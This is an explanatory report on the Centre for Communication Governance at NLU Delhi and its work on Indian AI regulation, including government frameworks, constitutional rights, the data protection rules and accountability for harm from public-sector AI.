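# The Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi on Indian AI regulation

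## The Centre and the government's approach to AI

The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) is a research centre at National Law University Delhi, a public university. It works on internet, personal data and artificial intelligence law, and much of its writing on AI responds to drafts the government has released for comment. India has no general statute on AI. Since 2018 the government has mostly relied on existing laws, regulators of individual sectors such as banking, and voluntary commitments by industry. CCG has asked for common AI principles grounded in constitutional rights, with stricter duties for the state and clear remedies for people harmed by AI systems. In the second half of 2026 the government began to talk about a dedicated AI law, but by early December it had not published the consultation paper it had promised.

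### The Centre

According to NLU Delhi, CCG was established in 2013 to draw Indian law schools into information law and policy. Daniel Mathew is the faculty director and Jhalak Mrignayani Kakkar is the executive director. The Technology and Society team works on free speech, assembly and privacy, while the Technology and National Security team works mainly on cybersecurity and cyber conflict. The university calls CCG the only academic centre in India dedicated to the field, but it is describing its own unit, and the claim depends on how narrowly the field is defined.

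NLU Delhi lists CCG's funders as the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Omidyar Network and the United Nations Development Programme. CCG's researchers have also written for publications of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In MeitY, CCG has taken money from the ministry that leads on AI policy and whose documents it most often criticises. The university gives no amounts, and the list alone does not show how much that support mattered.

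Consultation responses are CCG's most regular product. For 2019 and 2020, NLU Delhi lists thirteen formal submissions, nine to Indian public bodies and the rest to the United Nations and the Australian government. Two deal directly with AI, and several others deal with health records, open government data, "non-personal" data or a system for sharing data by consent. CCG came to AI from privacy and free speech law. This background shows in an early piece of public commentary, a 2019 HuffPost article in which Kritika Bhardwaj argued that facial recognition was unreliable and that the police should not be using it. The centre also produces academic articles, reports and newspaper commentary, helps legal teams in court cases, and maintains a database of privacy judgments from around the world. It runs the South Asian rounds of a media law moot court and an annual summer school with partners in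 Hamburg.

The university credits CCG with influence in two earlier disputes. One concerned intermediary liability, or when a service such as a social media platform is legally responsible for what its users post. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made "offensive" online messages a crime. According to NLU Delhi, the lawyers in the case submitted CCG's report on online intermediaries to the court and referred to it extensively. This is evidence that the lawyers found the report useful, but it does not establish that the judges relied on it. The university makes a more specific claim about net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike. It states that the telecom regulator took language from CCG's submission into its regulations on differential pricing.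 If so, CCG's consultation response changed the text of a binding rule, and CCG has since sought the same result on AI.

### From the national strategy to the Guidelines

The first of the government's AI documents came from NITI Aayog, its policy think tank. In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister told NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme, and later in 2018 it published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper. The paper is chiefly a plan for adopting AI. NITI Aayog chose five sectors where it expected AI to meet social needs: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. It wanted India to benefit from being a late mover by adapting technology that others had pioneered, and then export the results to other developing countries.

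NITI Aayog's 2018 paper runs to more than a hundred pages and covers ethics, privacy and security in one chapter of about six. In that chapter, NITI Aayog proposed ethics councils at the new research centres, a data protection framework, rules for particular sectors and the use of international standards. It also listed the lack of formal rules on anonymising data as a barrier to AI. The preference for sector rules over a general AI law therefore dates back to at least 2018, when India had no data protection statute either.

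Two years later, in 2020, NITI Aayog circulated two draft papers on responsible AI, one on principles and one on enforcement. It issued the final papers in 2021, the first on principles and the second on how to apply them. Also in 2020, a committee of the Department of Telecommunications published the AI Stack paper, which proposed a layered technical framework for AI in India. NLU Delhi records that CCG made submissions that year to NITI Aayog and on the AI Stack paper. These documents came from different parts of government and set out what officials hoped for, but they imposed no new duties on anyone.

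The government's position then wavered. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, according to Carnegie India (2024), yet around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the ministry went much further, issuing an advisory, effective immediately, that directed companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism. The episode gave industry a concrete example of abrupt regulation, and the ministry's next proposals were much softer.

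A MeitY subcommittee's report on AI governance went out for public comment on 6 January 2025. It promoted self-regulation, according to BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India’s AI Governance Guidelines*. In July the ministry formed a second committee to review the responses and finish the text, and on 5 November 2025 it released the AI Governance Guidelines, a national framework without legal force. Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists the second committee's members. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was the chair. The other members included officials, a researcher from Microsoft, a partner in a commercial law firm, two fellows of NITI Aayog and a co-founder of iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. None of the listed members came from a law faculty or a civil liberties group.

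### The case for existing law

*India AI Governance Guidelines* argues that India should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Its drafting committee reasoned that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can violate the Information Technology Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code. A developer who trains a model on personal data without consent falls under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the DPDP Act). Consumer, competition and employment laws apply to a company's conduct whether or not it involves software. The committee saw enforcement as the weak point and asked for it to be timely and consistent. It also wanted a master circular telling firms which laws apply to them.

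The second part of the case is the cost of compliance. The committee set economic growth, inclusion and global competitiveness as the primary goal at this stage, and it pointed to multilingual and voice-based services that give farmers, patients and students access to digital systems. Heavy compliance duties would fall on an industry that is still young. Voluntary codes can change as quickly as the technology does, and the committee expected them to produce evidence that regulators could later use to write binding rules. For the same reason, it proposed a national database of AI incidents. Organisations would report harms without fear of penalties, and officials would learn which harms occur in India and how often. A legislature that acted before this evidence existed would have to rely on risks identified elsewhere.

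The committee called for an urgent review of gaps in the law. For example, India bans prenatal sex determination to prevent sex-selective abortion, but the statute may need revision now that an AI model reading radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus. The committee also thought the Information Technology Act, which is more than two decades old, was unclear on how to classify systems that generate content. It proposed targeted amendments to address such gaps. The government's timetable, set out in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), schedules an analysis of gaps for the short term, amendments for the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks for the long term.

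The argument for relying on existing laws instead of a general AI statute is a serious one. Such a statute can duplicate duties that a bank or a hospital already has, and India's regulators have limited capacity, as the committee acknowledged. But the argument depends on existing laws working, and the committee itself noted that the DPDP Act, one of the argument's main examples, would take effect only once the government had notified the rules under it. The argument also assumes that victims can find out that an AI system harmed them and then find somewhere to complain. Yet the government's Press Information Bureau acknowledged in February 2026 that users often lack accessible and effective ways to seek redress, and that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

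Seven principles, which the committee called *sutras*, frame the whole document. It adapted them from a report that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had written for the financial sector in August 2025. In *India AI Governance Guidelines* they run as follows:

- Trust is the foundation: without trust in the technology, in the organisations behind it and in their supervisors, adoption will stall.
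- People first: humans should keep final control of AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- Fairness and equity: developers should design and test systems so that they do not discriminate, including against marginalised communities.
- Accountability: responsibility should follow a party's function, the risk of harm and the care it took.
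- Understandable by design: users and regulators should get explanations they can follow, so far as that is technically feasible.
- Safety, resilience and sustainability: systems should withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

The third principle stands out because it favours deployment in close cases. The committee included constitutional provisions among the existing laws it reviewed, but it took its principles from financial supervision. CCG wants to take them from the Constitution instead. This matters because a court can hold the state to a fundamental right, while an individual cannot sue to enforce a *sutra* in a voluntary framework.

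To carry out the principles, the committee proposed a small permanent body, the AI Governance Group, to coordinate policy across ministries. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had already set up, would test systems, do research and draft standards. Existing regulators would still handle enforcement; the Reserve Bank, for example, would apply the framework in finance.

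Five months later the ministry created the coordinating body under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* describes this as formally carrying out the committee's recommendation. MeitY announced the group on 13 April 2026, with IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as chair, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter of the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The expert committee followed within days. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy.

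These bodies coordinate and advise but do not hear complaints. On 19 December 2025, the junior minister for IT, Jitin Prasada, had already told the upper house of Parliament, in answer to a question, that the Guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies", and that India did not require a horizontal AI law, meaning one that covers all sectors, at this stage. The title of the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), nevertheless suggests a prohibition. The Guidelines have no legal force, so they cannot themselves forbid a deployment. Any restraint must come from a sector regulator with a statute behind it, and the title's assurance means little where no such regulator exists.

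### The turn towards a law in 2026

Officials left themselves room to legislate. Around the launch of the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government would not "be found wanting" if legislation became necessary, Business Standard reported. In December 2025 he still favoured restraint. He told an industry meeting that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid another unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). The government did introduce binding duties in February 2026, but it did so by amending rules under the Information Technology Act, and the duties cover only synthetic content on online platforms.

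On 3 July 2026 Krishnan changed his emphasis, saying that new rules under old laws had been adequate for the first concerns about AI but that "we may need to make a new law". He gave no timetable. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, also reports him saying that he and the minister had promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and that the time now seemed to be coming. Six days later, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Krishnan said the government would start discussions with stakeholders and begin drafting.

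This is arguably consistent with the Guidelines, which had ruled out a law only "at this stage". The timing is harder to reconcile, because the action plan left new laws to the long term and the Secretary was considering one eight months after its release. His stated reason was that threats had evolved. CCG's case for common rules rests on rights and remedies and would hold even if the technology did not change, so the government's change of mind does not mean it has accepted CCG's argument.

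Vaishnaw went further on 8 October 2026, promising a consultation paper within a month as the basis for future regulation. Safety was to be its most important subject, and it would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The minister kept much of the older approach. He said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", by which the government means building legal requirements into the design of systems. He also said that industry would bear the primary responsibility for the risks. He discussed the state's own use of AI in terms of procurement, explaining how departments would choose their suppliers. He did not suggest holding departments that use AI to a stricter standard than companies, which is one of CCG's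 central demands.

On 23 October, Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that the government was now promising the paper in the "coming weeks". Vaishnaw now said that the risks of AI warranted a law and that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses, but EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he set out no draft obligations. The one-month period he had first given for the paper ended in early November. On 6 December the paper was still unpublished, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). CCG has therefore had no proposal to respond to, and its views on what an Indian AI law should contain have to be drawn from the submissions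 and reports it wrote while the government was still arguing against one.

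## One set of AI principles, and a higher standard for the state

In 2020 CCG responded to two government papers on AI. The first response, in September, was to *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), a draft on ethical principles that the think tank NITI Aayog had prepared for an expert consultation in July. CCG then commented on the AI Stack paper from the Department of Telecommunications committee. In that second response, *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*, Jhalak Kakkar and Nidhi Singh explained that both government papers raised the same regulatory questions, so they drew heavily on the NITI Aayog response and added analysis of the telecom plan.

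The telecom committee divided its "stack" into six layers. Five dealt with infrastructure, storage, computing, applications and data exchange, and a sixth, for security and governance, ran across the rest. Technical standards can specify how data passes between two systems, but not whether the police should have a facial recognition system at all. Kakkar and Singh used the governance layer to discuss that larger question. They criticised the committee for appealing to internationally agreed principles without discussing what those principles required or how they fitted the Constitution.

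### The constitutional argument

Kakkar and Singh started from rights that the Constitution already guarantees. Article 14 promises everyone, citizen or not, equality before the law, and Article 15 forbids the state from discriminating on grounds of religion, race, sex, caste or place of birth. An AI system can undermine equality without anyone intending it, because it learns from data that reflects past inequality. Suppose an employer in a city centre trains a system to identify good employees, using punctuality as one measure. People from distant, poorer suburbs may arrive late more often, so the system may learn to reject applicants by address. Deleting sensitive details such as ethnicity from the data does not reliably prevent this, because other details can act as proxies for them.

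In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog recommended finding and reducing the biases in a dataset. Kakkar and Singh accepted this as a start but thought it missed the cause of biased data, which is a biased society. They called AI systems "socio-technical" because how a system behaves depends on the society around it as well as on its code. They also questioned the telecom committee's proposal to remedy bias by placing data under central controllers, because they could not see how central control would make the data fairer.

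Kakkar and Singh relied on *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017) for privacy. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the state may intrude on a person's private life only if a law permits the intrusion, the aim is legitimate, and the means are proportionate to that aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul added a fourth condition in a separate opinion, procedural guarantees against abuse, which Kakkar and Singh also wanted the government to meet. A police force that wanted to scan faces in a railway station would therefore need a statute authorising it and a specific purpose, and would have to show that scanning everyone was a proportionate way to achieve that purpose. Kakkar and Singh also asked for public consultation before the government installed such systems in public places. By then, the National Crime Records Bureau had already invited bids for a national facial recognition system.

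They said much less about free expression. They listed speech, peaceful assembly and association among the standards that AI rules must meet, but discussed equality and privacy in detail instead. On speech, they mainly warned that surveillance has a chilling effect on society.

The constitutional argument is strongest against the government, because fundamental rights mainly bind the state. A citizen can ask a court to apply the *Puttaswamy* test to a police database, but a job applicant rejected by a private company's software has no equally direct route. Anchoring AI principles in the Constitution settles what the rules for companies should protect, but Parliament or a regulator would still have to write the constitutional standard into those rules.

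### Common principles and sector rules

By 2020 several Indian regulators, chiefly in finance, had begun to work on AI in their own fields. Kakkar and Singh thought this valuable, since a financial regulator understands lending better than a general AI authority would. But they saw two weaknesses in relying on these regulators alone. Regulators working separately could adopt different approaches, which would fragment the system and leave businesses uncertain. Some would also lack the technical staff to inspect an AI system.

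Kakkar and Singh proposed a common framework of principles for every sector, which sector regulators would apply with technical support. The government would also amend existing statutes that assume a human decision-maker. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, for example, regulates drivers, so it would need changes before autonomous vehicles could use the roads. They predicted that sector rules would conflict, but gave no example of two Indian regulators whose AI rules already did.

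CCG left the legal form of AI regulation open in 2020. It suggested "an overarching legislation or framework" in one passage, asked for a detailed policy framework in another, and thought the telecom committee's governance layer might also serve. But it also wanted developers of high-risk systems to keep records of their training data and methods, with rules on how long to keep them and which authorities could inspect them. For particularly sensitive sectors, it pointed to the 2020 rules that require medical devices to be registered with a central authority before sale. These proposals would need a statute, new or existing, because a voluntary code cannot compel a company to open its records or keep an unregistered product off the market.

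### Why the state should meet a higher standard

Kakkar and Singh used European proposals as a model for making rules stricter as the risk increases. The European Commission was considering heavier duties for high-risk uses, which it would identify by both sector and intended use. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels, from no regulation for harmless systems, such as vending machine software, to a complete ban on the most dangerous.

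Kakkar and Singh argued more narrowly that India should, at the very least, consider a higher threshold when government institutions use AI, especially where it directly affects citizens' rights, as in welfare benefits, surveillance, law enforcement and criminal sentencing. Errors in these areas can affect a large part of the population. Another reason, which they did not state, is that people cannot choose a different police force or ration office the way they can try another bank if one turns them down.

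Most of their evidence came from the United States. They cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which found racial bias in the software that some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They also cited Virginia Eubanks's work on how automated eligibility decisions had harmed poor Americans on welfare. Their main Indian example was the southern state of Telangana, which had begun using AI and data analytics in its subsidised food ration system. They feared that such a system could classify poor families as not poor or carry over caste and class bias, but they said it was still at a preliminary stage and reported no case of either. The American cases show that the danger is real, but not how common it was in India.

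The submission spreads the requirements of the higher threshold across different chapters instead of listing them together. They are the *Puttaswamy* conditions, public consultation on facial recognition, human review of decisions about benefits, and stricter audits for riskier systems. Kakkar and Singh did not say which body would approve a police system or have the power to stop one. This is a serious gap, because a department that judges its own compliance has a strong incentive to find that it complies.

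Kakkar and Singh's last regulatory concern was AI systems that move between countries. NITI Aayog's "AI garage" export plan would send Indian systems abroad, while India would probably import others from the United States, the European Union and China. A system can work well where its developers trained it and fail elsewhere. Even within India, a diagnostic tool trained on records from well-equipped city hospitals may perform badly in a rural clinic, where the telecom committee hoped AI would make up for the shortage of doctors. They asked for standards and procedures to check such systems before use in a new setting, but did not design the checks.

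### Oversight, checklists and model cards

For safety, Kakkar and Singh's submission proposed human oversight that varies with a system's purpose and its effect on people. An official would review an AI system's decision on welfare benefits before it took effect, known as having a "human in the loop". A self-driving car cannot wait for approval of every turn, so a person would need to be able to intervene in real time. In less sensitive settings, someone would need to review a decision only when a user challenged it. Systems that keep learning after release would also undergo periodic assessment.

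For equality, Kakkar and Singh borrowed a checklist from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. One question is whether the system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, directly or through a proxy. Another is whether the algorithm or its training data puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If so, there is a preliminary case of indirect discrimination, and the organisation using the system must point to a legitimate aim that could justify it. An assessor then decides how far that defence holds. Riskier uses would get stricter checks. A company might complete the checklist itself for a minor use, while an external auditor or a regulator would do so for a dangerous one. Kakkar and Singh offered the list as a model and did not draft an Indian version, which would have to deal with caste.

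The two government papers disagreed about transparency. NITI Aayog thought that publishing an algorithm would not solve the problem and preferred explaining how a system reached its decisions, while the telecom committee favoured open algorithms. Kakkar and Singh accepted that complete transparency might be impossible, since even developers cannot always explain a result. They proposed model cards, an idea from Google. These short documents accompany a trained model, describe its intended uses and report how well it performed under different conditions and for different cultural and demographic groups. A hospital could use one to see whether the developer had tested a diagnostic model on patients like its own. A card's value depends on which groups the developer chose to test, so one prepared for American buyers might leave out the divisions that matter most in India. Kakkar and Singh also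 wanted regulations to require clear information about a system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and to require that people be told when they were dealing with AI.

### What NITI Aayog had already proposed, and what it changed

Several of these ideas were already in the July 2020 NITI Aayog draft that CCG was responding to. NITI Aayog had derived seven principles from the Constitution. It had noted that India lacked AI-specific guidelines and that overarching principles would help in forming standards and regulations. It believed that existing law covered most of the harms but needed to adapt, and that the state would have to explain administrative decisions it made with AI. In its self-assessment guide, it asked developers to compare error rates across population groups and to set up a way for people to complain. The charge that officials had neglected constitutional principles therefore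 applies much more to the telecom committee than to NITI Aayog.

NITI Aayog's next draft, *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, came out in November 2020, after CCG's first response. It proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology to advise the government and coordinate sector regulators, which would continue to enforce the rules. Companies would generally regulate themselves, but the government could make compliance compulsory for high-risk uses. When a public body bought an AI system, an ethics committee could assess its possible harm and recommend whether to approve it. The committee would include a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and someone from the community of users. This partly answered the question of who checks the state, although the committee's secretary would come from the organisation whose system was under review.

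NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1*, the first of the final papers, published in February 2021, linked the principles to articles of the Constitution on equality, discrimination, life and privacy, and economic welfare. It did not include Article 19, on free expression, which Kakkar and Singh had cited. It called for common principles and rules graded by risk, and described human intervention as a typical safeguard for consequential decisions, such as identifying who should receive benefits. Its example was India's public health insurance scheme, in which an AI system flags claims that may be fraudulent. Investigators then examine the claim, and the hospital may have to wait for its money, but the patient's treatment continues. NITI Aayog also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, which is a weakness in any plan that depends on human reviewers.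 An appendix described model cards, which had not been in the July draft.

Part 2 followed in August and dealt with enforcement. Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, recommended that the government consider closer scrutiny and compulsory safeguards wherever an AI system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to cause harm. This would cover most of the government uses that worried CCG. But the test depends on risk, while Kakkar and Singh wanted state use itself to count as a reason for stricter rules. The two approaches would differ most over systems that departments describe as routine, because under a pure risk test an official could avoid extra scrutiny by rating the risk as low.

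The final text was softer on public procurement than the November draft. The ethics committee became a body of experts that departments might set up for some projects, and Satish and Syal warned against adding regulatory layers to an already slow process. They shared CCG's concern about conflicting rules but, unlike CCG, thought that leaving existing regulators in charge for the time being would avoid confusion, with the proposed council working to keep policies consistent. New legislation might follow as high-risk uses matured.

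The final papers moved closer to CCG's position on model cards and on stricter treatment of uses that threaten rights, but CCG may not have caused the change. Google's researchers had already published the idea of model cards, and NITI Aayog presented them alongside similar schemes from Microsoft and IBM. Both final papers acknowledge the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, another Indian research organisation, but not CCG. CCG could still have influenced them, since NITI Aayog said it had also used comments from wider public consultations.

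### The objection that AI needs no regime of its own

In February 2025 the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, sent MeitY comments on the ministry's subcommittee report. The comments were not about CCG's work, but they challenge its case for common AI principles. The group called "AI" a marketing term for many kinds of computing, some of them decades old. It argued that a diagnostic program belongs under medical regulation and a navigation program under aviation regulation, and that the two have little in common that a general rule could usefully address. It saw little value in broad principles without evidence of the distinct problems that machine learning causes in a particular setting. It added that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so a victim could challenge a discriminatory AI system under existing law.

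This objection is partly right. Kakkar and Singh admitted that a regulatory framework would need a definition of AI both precise enough to apply and flexible enough to last, and they did not supply one. Their work also shows that AI is not always the problem. They listed poor internet connections among the dangers of automated ration systems, and a poor connection can deny a family food whether or not the system uses machine learning. A higher standard that applied only to "AI" would not cover a crude spreadsheet formula that did the same damage. It would be better to apply the standard to the type of decision, for example any automated decision to refuse a benefit.

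The objection is weaker on proof and remedies. The Internet Governance Project said a victim could go to court if an application "can be proven to discriminate", but an opaque system makes discrimination hard to prove. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Records and model cards would help provide that evidence, and there is a good case for requiring them in every sector where software makes important decisions about people. The group also expected contracts to settle many questions of liability. That may work between a hospital and its software supplier, but a family that loses its rations has no contract with the company that built the system.

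The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Both accept sector-specific rules, and the Internet Governance Project agreed that high-risk or sensitive uses may need more state intervention. Its argument is a good reason to keep common principles few and practical, but not to hold a police force to the same standard as a music app.

### The telecom regulator and the Supreme Court in 2026

Rai (2026) reports in *TRAI & AI* that the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems on 30 October 2026. A week earlier, the government was still promising a consultation paper on a general AI law. A sector regulator was therefore drafting its own rules before common ones existed, which Kakkar and Singh had warned about six years earlier.

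It is too early to call the result fragmentation, because a single draft doesn't show a conflict and regulators that start separately may still write compatible rules. In 2019 the securities regulator told brokers and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used, according to NITI Aayog, and such a duty could be compatible with guidelines for telecom companies. Common principles can also grow out of sector work, as the *sutras* of the AI Governance Guidelines did. CCG's prediction would come true if, say, a company that sells the same fraud-detection system to banks and telecom operators had to meet incompatible tests for bias. The telecom draft makes such conflicts easier to check for, because it can be compared with other regulators' rules.

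The more important event for CCG's argument about the state was the Supreme Court's refusal on 13 August 2026 to entertain a petition asking it to set guidelines for the use of AI by the Union and state governments. *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the Court instead asked the central government to consider a representation, a formal request to the authorities.

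The Court declined to write general guidelines, but it did not find that any government system complies with the Constitution. Someone harmed by a particular system can still bring a case and invoke *Puttaswamy*. But that person must first learn that the state used AI, then obtain enough evidence to challenge it, and a judgment may come long after the harm. The petition sought safeguards that would apply in advance, and the Court passed that request to the government, whose conduct the safeguards would restrain. For now, a higher standard for public-sector AI would have to come from Parliament or the government.

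## Personal data, and who answers for harm

A person who wants to challenge an AI system first needs to know what data it used about her. When CCG responded to the telecom committee in 2020, India had no general data protection statute to help her find out. A bill was before Parliament, and Kakkar and Singh examined how well it would work for AI.

### Consent, anonymity and inference

Data protection law usually relies on notice and consent. An organisation tells people what it will collect and why, and they agree or refuse. Kakkar and Singh pointed out that an organisation using AI may not know what it will later derive from the data, so it cannot accurately tell people how their data will be used. The sensors that support self-driving cars, for example, pass data to other AI systems whose use of it is hard to explain. AI can also infer information that people never provided. A model may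 predict Parkinson's disease before the patient knows about it, and a bank or life insurer that saw the prediction could act on it. In *Response to Call for Inputs*, a paper for the United Nations human rights office, Kakkar and Singh warned that large-scale data analysis could make traditional consent "meaningless".

Anonymising data is the usual alternative to asking for consent, but machine learning can sometimes re-identify people in an anonymised dataset. The 2019 bill largely left anonymised data outside its scope, although the proposed regulator could have set standards for anonymisation. In 2020 a government committee proposed compulsory sharing of "non-personal" data among businesses, communities and the state, partly to help India's AI industry. Some of this would be personal data with the identifying details removed. If someone later re-identified the people in it, many organisations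 would already hold sensitive information about them, obtained under the looser rules. Kakkar and Singh wanted the government to decide who could access such datasets, and under what security rules, before building them.

They objected to the bill's list of seven elements for a company's "privacy by design" policy, preferring a general duty that could develop with the technology. They also questioned a "regulatory sandbox" in which the regulator could relax limits on the use and retention of data for companies developing AI. Most importantly, they asked for a right to object to decisions made solely by automated means. The bill lacked such a right, which European law provides.

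Kakkar and Singh accepted that individual rights over data have limits. A company may be unable to isolate one person's records within a training set, so it cannot always stop using them on request. Developers also keep old datasets to retrain and test their models, so Kakkar and Singh thought the law might have to settle erasure requests case by case. They cited advice to prioritise correcting data that directly affects the individual, since one mistake among millions of training examples rarely does. These concessions are sensible, but they make the right to object more important, because people who have little control over training data need a way to contest a model's outputs.

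India never enacted the 2019 bill. The DPDP Act of August 2023 replaced it and also contains no right to object to automated decisions.

Kakkar and Singh also wanted organisations to learn from each other's failures, as happens in aviation. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, a country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident must investigate the cause. The investigators try to prevent another accident and do not apportion blame. Kakkar and Singh suggested similar reports for AI incidents involving significant breaches of privacy or security. The system's creator would have to give investigators enough information to do their work. The submission's summary refers to organisations sharing the reports, but its main text refers to countries. Sharing between countries would require an international agreement, while an Indian regulator could arrange sharing between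 hospitals by itself. The incident database in the AI Governance Guidelines is domestic and has the same aim of learning without penalties. Neither scheme compensates victims, who need a separate remedy.

### The DPDP Rules

The government published draft rules for the DPDP Act on 3 January 2025 and invited comments until 18 February, according to Deloitte's *Tax alert* (2025). The Press Information Bureau presented the draft as a way to protect citizens' data while securing "innovation-driven and inclusive growth".

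In its *Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) welcomed the move to put the Act into effect but saw "critical gaps" on children's data, consent managers, notices, exemptions for state agencies and retention. A consent manager is a registered service through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. CCG also hoped for final Rules soon, with a clear timeline. Its public summary lists the topics but doesn't include its arguments or the wording it wanted.

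The Centre for Communication Governance got the timeline it sought. The Leaflet's *India’s new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* records that the government notified the Rules on 13 November 2025. They phase in over 18 months. The provisions setting up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately, but organisations do not have to comply in full until May 2027, according to The Legal Quorum.

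On CCG's other points the results were mixed:

- **Children's data.** The draft required verifiable consent from a parent and proposed exemptions for educational institutions and child welfare organisations, Lokmat Times reported. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* describes the exemptions by purpose in the final Rules as narrow, covering only health and safety. This matters for AI tutors and companion apps, which collect a great deal of what children write.
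- **Notices and consent managers.** The final Rules require clear notices that specify purposes, and consent managers must be based in India, according to Mondaq's *From Draft to Reality*. A company relying on consent to train a model would therefore have to name that purpose. A consent manager could help someone withdraw consent later, but withdrawal would not remove what a trained model had already learned.
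- **Retention.** The draft told large e-commerce, gaming and social media platforms to erase personal data after three years without contact from the user. The final Rules added a minimum retention period of one year, mainly so that organisations could answer requests from state agencies, as IAPP explains. CCG had listed retention as a gap in people's rights, and a new duty to keep data for the state's benefit is unlikely to be the remedy it had in mind.
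- **State exemptions.** These remain wide. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* lists national security, public order, foreign relations and crime prevention among the exempt purposes. Police use of facial recognition could fall under the last of these, and policing is one of the areas where CCG wanted a higher standard for the state.

Two other exemptions may affect AI developers more than anything CCG named. The Act broadly exempts personal data that has been publicly disclosed, which helps companies that train models on text and images from the open web. It also exempts research and statistics, unless someone uses the results to make decisions about identifiable people. A university could therefore study patterns in welfare records, but the exemption would not cover a department that used the same analysis to decide who receives a pension.

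The Rules also give organisations 90 days to respond to grievances. The Board can impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for security failures, with appeals to a tribunal. Critics doubt how freely the Board will use these powers. The Legal Quorum questions its independence from the government, and in The Federal's *DPDP rules*, the digital rights activist Nikhil Pahwa criticises weak oversight, broad state exemptions and gaps around AI.

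### Before, during and after deployment

Data protection law governs how an organisation handles information, but it does not settle who should answer for an AI system's bad decision. To address that question, Kakkar and Singh divided accountability into three stages.

The first comes before deployment, when the system goes through an audit. Kakkar and Singh adopted a five-step method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues had presented in January 2020. Auditors begin by examining the system's purpose and likely social effects. They then identify the people and departments involved and record who was responsible for what. Next they collect documents on the data, the model and the assumptions behind it, which shows whether anything is missing. They test the system with hostile behaviour and with improbable, extreme cases that are likely to make it fail. Finally, the developers or outside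 auditors plan how to reduce the risks found. Raji and colleagues designed the method for a company's internal auditors, but Kakkar and Singh wanted outside auditors and regulators to use it too.

During deployment, the development team would keep recording changes to the system and watching for errors. A clean audit before launch is not enough, because real data always includes cases nobody anticipated.

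People would need somewhere to complain about AI systems after deployment. Kakkar and Singh took two possible models from a report by Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy. One is an AI ombudsperson, who would audit uses of AI that members of the public reported as unfair. The other is a guided complaint process, as simple as filing a request under India's Right to Information Act, through which people could alert the authorities to faults. They wanted redress to cover both the harm and victims' costs, but did not say whether the ombudsperson could order an organisation to pay, reverse a decision or switch a system off. The guided process is weaker still on its own, because it helps only if someone has a duty to act on the complaints.

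Kakkar and Singh were also unclear about how fault would be shared. Duties would fall on whichever party was best placed to deal with a risk, such as the developer or the organisation using the system. But they expressly kept this kind of accountability separate from legal liability. Their rule would set out what a developer and its customer must each do, but not how much each must pay when both have failed.

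### An invented case

Kamala, a hypothetical claimant, is a widow who lives on a state pension. The welfare department uses a private company's software to compare the pension rolls with other government records. The software wrongly matches her with a woman of the same name who owns a car, and the department stops Kamala's pension without checking the match.

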